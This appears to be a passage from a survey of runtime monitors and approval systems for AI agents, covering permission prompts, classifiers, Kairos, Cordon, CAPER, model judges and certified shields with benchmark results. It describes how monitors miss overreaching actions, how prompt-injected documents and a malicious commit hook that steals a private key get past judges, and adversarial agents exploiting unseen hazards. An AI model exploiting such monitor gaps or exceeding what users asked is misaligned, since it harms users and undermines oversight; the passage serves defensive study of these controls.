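A person could easily tell the stolen card from the theft, but a monitor that escalates every action it can't decide will prompt people very often. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those requests were presumably legitimate, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Still, someone who approves requests that often may well have stopped reading them by the time one should be refused.

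IronCurtain has an optional auto-approver, a language model that answers some escalations for the owner. It approves an action only if the owner's instructions explicitly cover it. For example, it approves a `git push` if the owner has written "Push my changes to origin", but the request always goes to the owner if they have written only "go ahead" or "continue".

The auto-approver receives the owner's prompt and a sanitised description of the request, and decides in a single turn. It doesn't read the web pages, files or emails that the agent has read, so an attacker has little chance to influence it. This also limits what it can check. It can confirm that the owner asked for a push, but presumably not that the commits contain only what the owner wanted. Provos acknowledges in *IronCurtain* that it may approve an action wrongly, so owners have to turn it on themselves, but he gives no error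 rate.

Claude Code's auto mode sends shell commands to a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' outputs. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the classifier missed 17% of real actions that went further than the user wanted. If the misses were independent, an agent that attempted four such actions would have about an even chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.83⁴ ≈ 0.53).

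### Holding effects back

The approver often lacks the evidence needed to judge an action. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent setting up a code repository. A guide from the web tells it to install a hook, a script that git runs before every commit. Many projects use hooks, so a monitor that refused them all would block legitimate work. But a hook can also run an attacker's code, and this may become apparent only when the hook runs.

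Kairos runs the agent in a virtual machine and can defer an action as well as allow or deny it. When it defers the creation of a commit hook, for example, it writes the file to a copy of the project that only the agent can read, and the agent continues working. In this example, the agent's next commit runs the hook, which tries to send the user's private key to an outside server. The policy blocks that request, and a judge then discards the hook for the attempt. The judge can be a person, but in the tests it was a language model. If the hook had only checked code formatting, the judge could have released it, and Kairos would have applied the staged change to the real project. Kairos therefore resembles an edit automaton, which can suppress an action and insert it later.

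Whether Kairos can hold an effect depends on what the effect touches:

| Effect | What Kairos does while the effect is undecided |
|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a project file | Makes the change in a copy |
| A request whose reply the agent doesn't need, such as posting a message | Delays the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply |
| A request whose reply the agent needs, such as fetching a web page | Can't hold it, so the judge decides before the request leaves |
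| The agent's answer to the user | Lets it through without a check |

A bank payment could wait in this way if the assistant didn't need the payment's reference number for its next step. The request to freeze a stolen card could wait too, but the thief could keep using the card in the meantime.

Kairos can discard files, but it can't remove what the model has already read, including a stand-in reply for a message that was never sent. So after a refusal, it tells the agent which effects it withheld and that the rest of the task still stands.

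The judge has limited authority. Kairos first applies any rule that forbids the effect. It then releases the effect if the values that steer it, such as a recipient or a command, come from a trusted source and its data may go to that destination. The judge decides only what remains and can't overturn a refusal. A failed or unreadable answer from the judge counts as a refusal. If the isolation and the monitor work, no effect leaves before Kairos releases it, whatever the agent does. Hempel and colleagues offer no such guarantee that the judge releases the right effects, and they measured its performance on three benchmarks:

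| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence → Kairos | Benign utility, no defence → Kairos | User's task completed under attack, no defence → Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% | 59.8% → 69.5% |
| AgentDyn (open-ended tasks) | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 51.7% | 55.5% → 37.1% |
| AutoDojo (attacks rewritten to beat the defence) | 52.4% → 8.8% | 66.7% → 65.3% | not reported |

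On AgentDojo, a strict version that refused everything the policy couldn't approve completed 42.7% of benign tasks and stopped about as many attacks as the full version. Deferral and the judge therefore doubled the number of benign tasks completed without measurably weakening security. In the benign runs, the policy released 83% of effects by itself, and the judge wrongly refused only one of the others.

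The other two benchmarks show the weaknesses. On AgentDyn, later steps often depended on effects that Kairos was still holding. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, but those that continued past two or more kept only 62%. On AutoDojo, the successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge treated the document's instructions as the user's.

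These tests probably overstate how well the design would work in deployment. The benchmarks simulate their tools, so Hempel and colleagues replaced the virtual machine's boundary with an adapter that passed on each tool's name and arguments. The policy also listed which tools were reversible and which argument held the destination. At a real boundary, Kairos would receive only file operations and web requests, and the policy would probably have to leave more decisions to the judge.

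Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, hold back a whole task. In their example, an agent reads logs that contain an access key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each step is routine, but the summary may carry the key into the message. Cordon treats the task as a transaction, a group of operations that take effect together or not at all:

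1. **Prepare.** Cordon makes file changes in a shadow copy and puts messages and other outside actions in an outbox. It also records which results the agent derived from which earlier ones.
2. **Validate.** It checks the complete chain, here from the logs through the summary to the message, against the policy and the agent's authority.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the chain passes, Cordon applies the file changes and sends the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

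Cordon can delay a message but can't recall it once sent. It keeps a record of sent messages so that someone can try to repair any damage, and so that a crash doesn't make it send the same message twice. Each approval covers one action, one destination and a limited time.

Cordon stopped the harmful effect before it became permanent in all 45 workflows designed to cause harm. Stand-ins for existing kinds of defence stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only afterwards. The comparison favours Cordon, because Chen and colleagues built the workflows around risks that spread over several steps and wrote the stand-ins themselves as simplified versions of other defences. Cordon still relies on rules. In one case, holding back a clean-up command's deletions let Cordon count them, and it stopped the command because the number exceeded a limit that somebody had to set in the policy.

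### A trial run of each command

A large share of the actions that no rule decides are shell commands, because it may be hard to tell from a command's text what it will do. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, which removes old build files and compiles a program again. The project's Makefile defines what "clean" deletes, so the same command deletes only the build folder in one project but the source code and the whole history in another. An approver that reads only the command can't tell which of these will happen.

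The CAPER system runs a command before deciding whether to allow it. It takes a snapshot of the container, runs the command once with the network disabled, and withholds the output from the agent. It then reduces the record of system calls to a short report that lists changed files, attempted connections, output and any credentials read. A language model compares the report with the user's task. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the new state and gives the agent the output. If the model refuses, CAPER restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

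Wu and colleagues tested the value of this evidence on 102 tasks they built, in which a tool the user asked for secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the safe version is always a mistake.

| What the approving model receives | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | none |
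| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects (CAPER) | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and the observed effects, without the conversation | 1.0% | 0% |

Predicting the effects prevented as much harm as observing them, but with predictions the approver remained suspicious of harmless tools. It could separate the twins only when it had the observed effects. The approver also needs the conversation when a user might have asked for a deletion, because it has to know what the request was. The last row doesn't cover such cases, since the user never wanted the hidden damage in these tasks.

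The timing of the decision also matters. The YoloFS system shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it decide whether to undo them. The agent reverted changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, but 36 tasks (35.3%) still ended in harm.

On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 programming tasks, CAPER reduced harmful outcomes from 19.7% to 6.7%. The share of tasks completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%, mainly because the agent declined or paused more often. The sandbox added about half a second to each approved command, and the approver typically took another 3.2 seconds.

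Rollback restores only the container's files, so CAPER can't test a command that needs a live outside service without risking a permanent effect. Wu and colleagues suggest a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder. A single trial can also miss harm, because a tool may behave differently at another time, detect that it is in a sandbox, or spread its damage over several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to CAPER in these ways.

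### A model as judge of every action

A simpler design leaves out the staging and has a language model judge each action from the conversation. The model can apply requirements that nobody has managed to write as rules, such as those that depend on whether a customer's message describes an emergency.

In the comparison with PolicyGuard described earlier, the agent completed about as many airline tasks with such a judge as with NOMOS, but the average conversation took 74% longer. The judge made one model call for every decision about a change to the airline's records, which came to 347 calls in 250 conversations, and it refused 173 of the changes. NOMOS used 40 model calls to compile the policy and none afterwards, so the number of calls doesn't grow with the number of customers. The judge's extra calls brought no clear benefit in this comparison, but rules cover the airline policy fairly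 well, so it is a poor test of a judge's main advantage.

A judge's verdicts also depend on which model is used. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Hempel and colleagues tried judges of three sizes with three agents. They scored each combination by multiplying benign utility by the share of attacks that failed. The smallest judge lowered this score by 10.7 to 12.5 points compared with larger judges for two of the agents, but did not lower it for the third.

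Better models won't solve the problem if the judge can't observe an action's effects. In the SABER tests, 14.8% to 18.8% of tasks ended in harm under five existing approval systems that decided from text, only slightly below the 19.7% with no approval system.

It therefore makes sense to apply fixed rules first and use the judge only for actions they leave undecided. In Kairos, this arrangement made the models process 17.7% more tokens in ordinary use and 33.6% more under attack. The rules' refusals still hold, but the judge can miss harmful actions among those that reach it.

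### Certificates for hazards nobody has observed

A different approach uses an agent's logs to estimate the risk of harm and blocks enough actions to keep that risk below a chosen limit. This produces a certificate, a proven upper bound on the probability of harm. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) show how such a certificate can fail and how to repair it.

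They describe the agent's situation with a few true-or-false facts, such as whether it has permission to write files and whether the user has confirmed the task. Each combination of facts is a state. A monitor, which they call a shield, lists the permitted actions in each state and always lets the agent stop and hand over to a person. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The greatest possible risk of harm within k steps is then

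V_k(s) = max over permitted a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′),

where V is 1 in any state where harm has occurred and 0 after a safe stop. The maximum assumes that the agent always picks the most dangerous permitted action. The bound therefore holds for every agent behind the shield, and a company can replace the model without calculating it again.

The probabilities have to come from logs. Baheri and Wei simulated a file system with two routes to irreversible harm and recorded 4,000 runs of a competent agent that took neither. A "plug-in" shield treated the observed frequencies as exact. Because the logs contained no harm, the shield gave the unseen hazards probability zero, certified zero risk and blocked no actions. An adversarial agent then caused harm on all 200 random seeds.

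The robust shield considers every set of probabilities that the logs can't rule out and uses the worst. For each pair of state and action, it allows the true probabilities to differ from the observed frequencies by a total of up to

β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2^k − 2) · R / δ ) ).

Here n is the number of observations used, k is now the number of possible outcomes, R is the number of such pairs, and δ is the accepted chance that the logs were misleading. If there are 100 pairs with two possible outcomes each, δ is 5%, and the agent has taken an action 4,000 times without harm, then β is about 0.064. Raising one outcome's probability means lowering another's by the same amount, so the shield uses a risk of harm of up to half of β, or 3.2%. If an action has fewer observations than the method requires, the shield sets the probability of the worst possible outcome to 1. An untried action that could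 lead to harm is therefore effectively forbidden.

Baheri and Wei compared several shields built from the same logs:

| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with an adversarial agent | Pairs of state and action forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbid anything seen fewer than 10 times | none given | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Robust | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

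The competent agent succeeded in 99% of its runs behind each of these shields, so their caution did not hurt its performance here, but caution can have much greater drawbacks. In a second test, on a grid where moves sometimes slipped, the robust shield forbade half of all pairs. It certified a risk of 7.2% when the true worst-case risk was 0.9%.

The same file-system shield also worked for agents it had not been fitted to. A scripted agent and three small language models, each at two settings, ran 1,050 episodes behind it, some with injected instructions, and none ended in harm. Without the shield, up to 84.7% of an agent's episodes ended in harm. However, these environments are small and artificial, with a handful of tools and facts.

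For the actions it permits, the certificate provides less certainty than a fixed denial. It guarantees only, with a chosen confidence, that the risk in one task stays below a limit, so a company that runs many tasks has to add up those risks. The certificate can cover harms that never appear in the logs, but only if an engineer has listed every possible outcome of every action. If the list omits one, the guarantee fails.

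The calculation also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact about user confirmation, a statistical test on the logs detected the problem in four of the seven pairs it could examine. Passing that test doesn't prove that the facts are sufficient. A developer can allow for an error of size η in this assumption, which adds up to Tη/2 to the certified risk over T steps. Over ten steps, an error of 0.02 could add ten percentage points.
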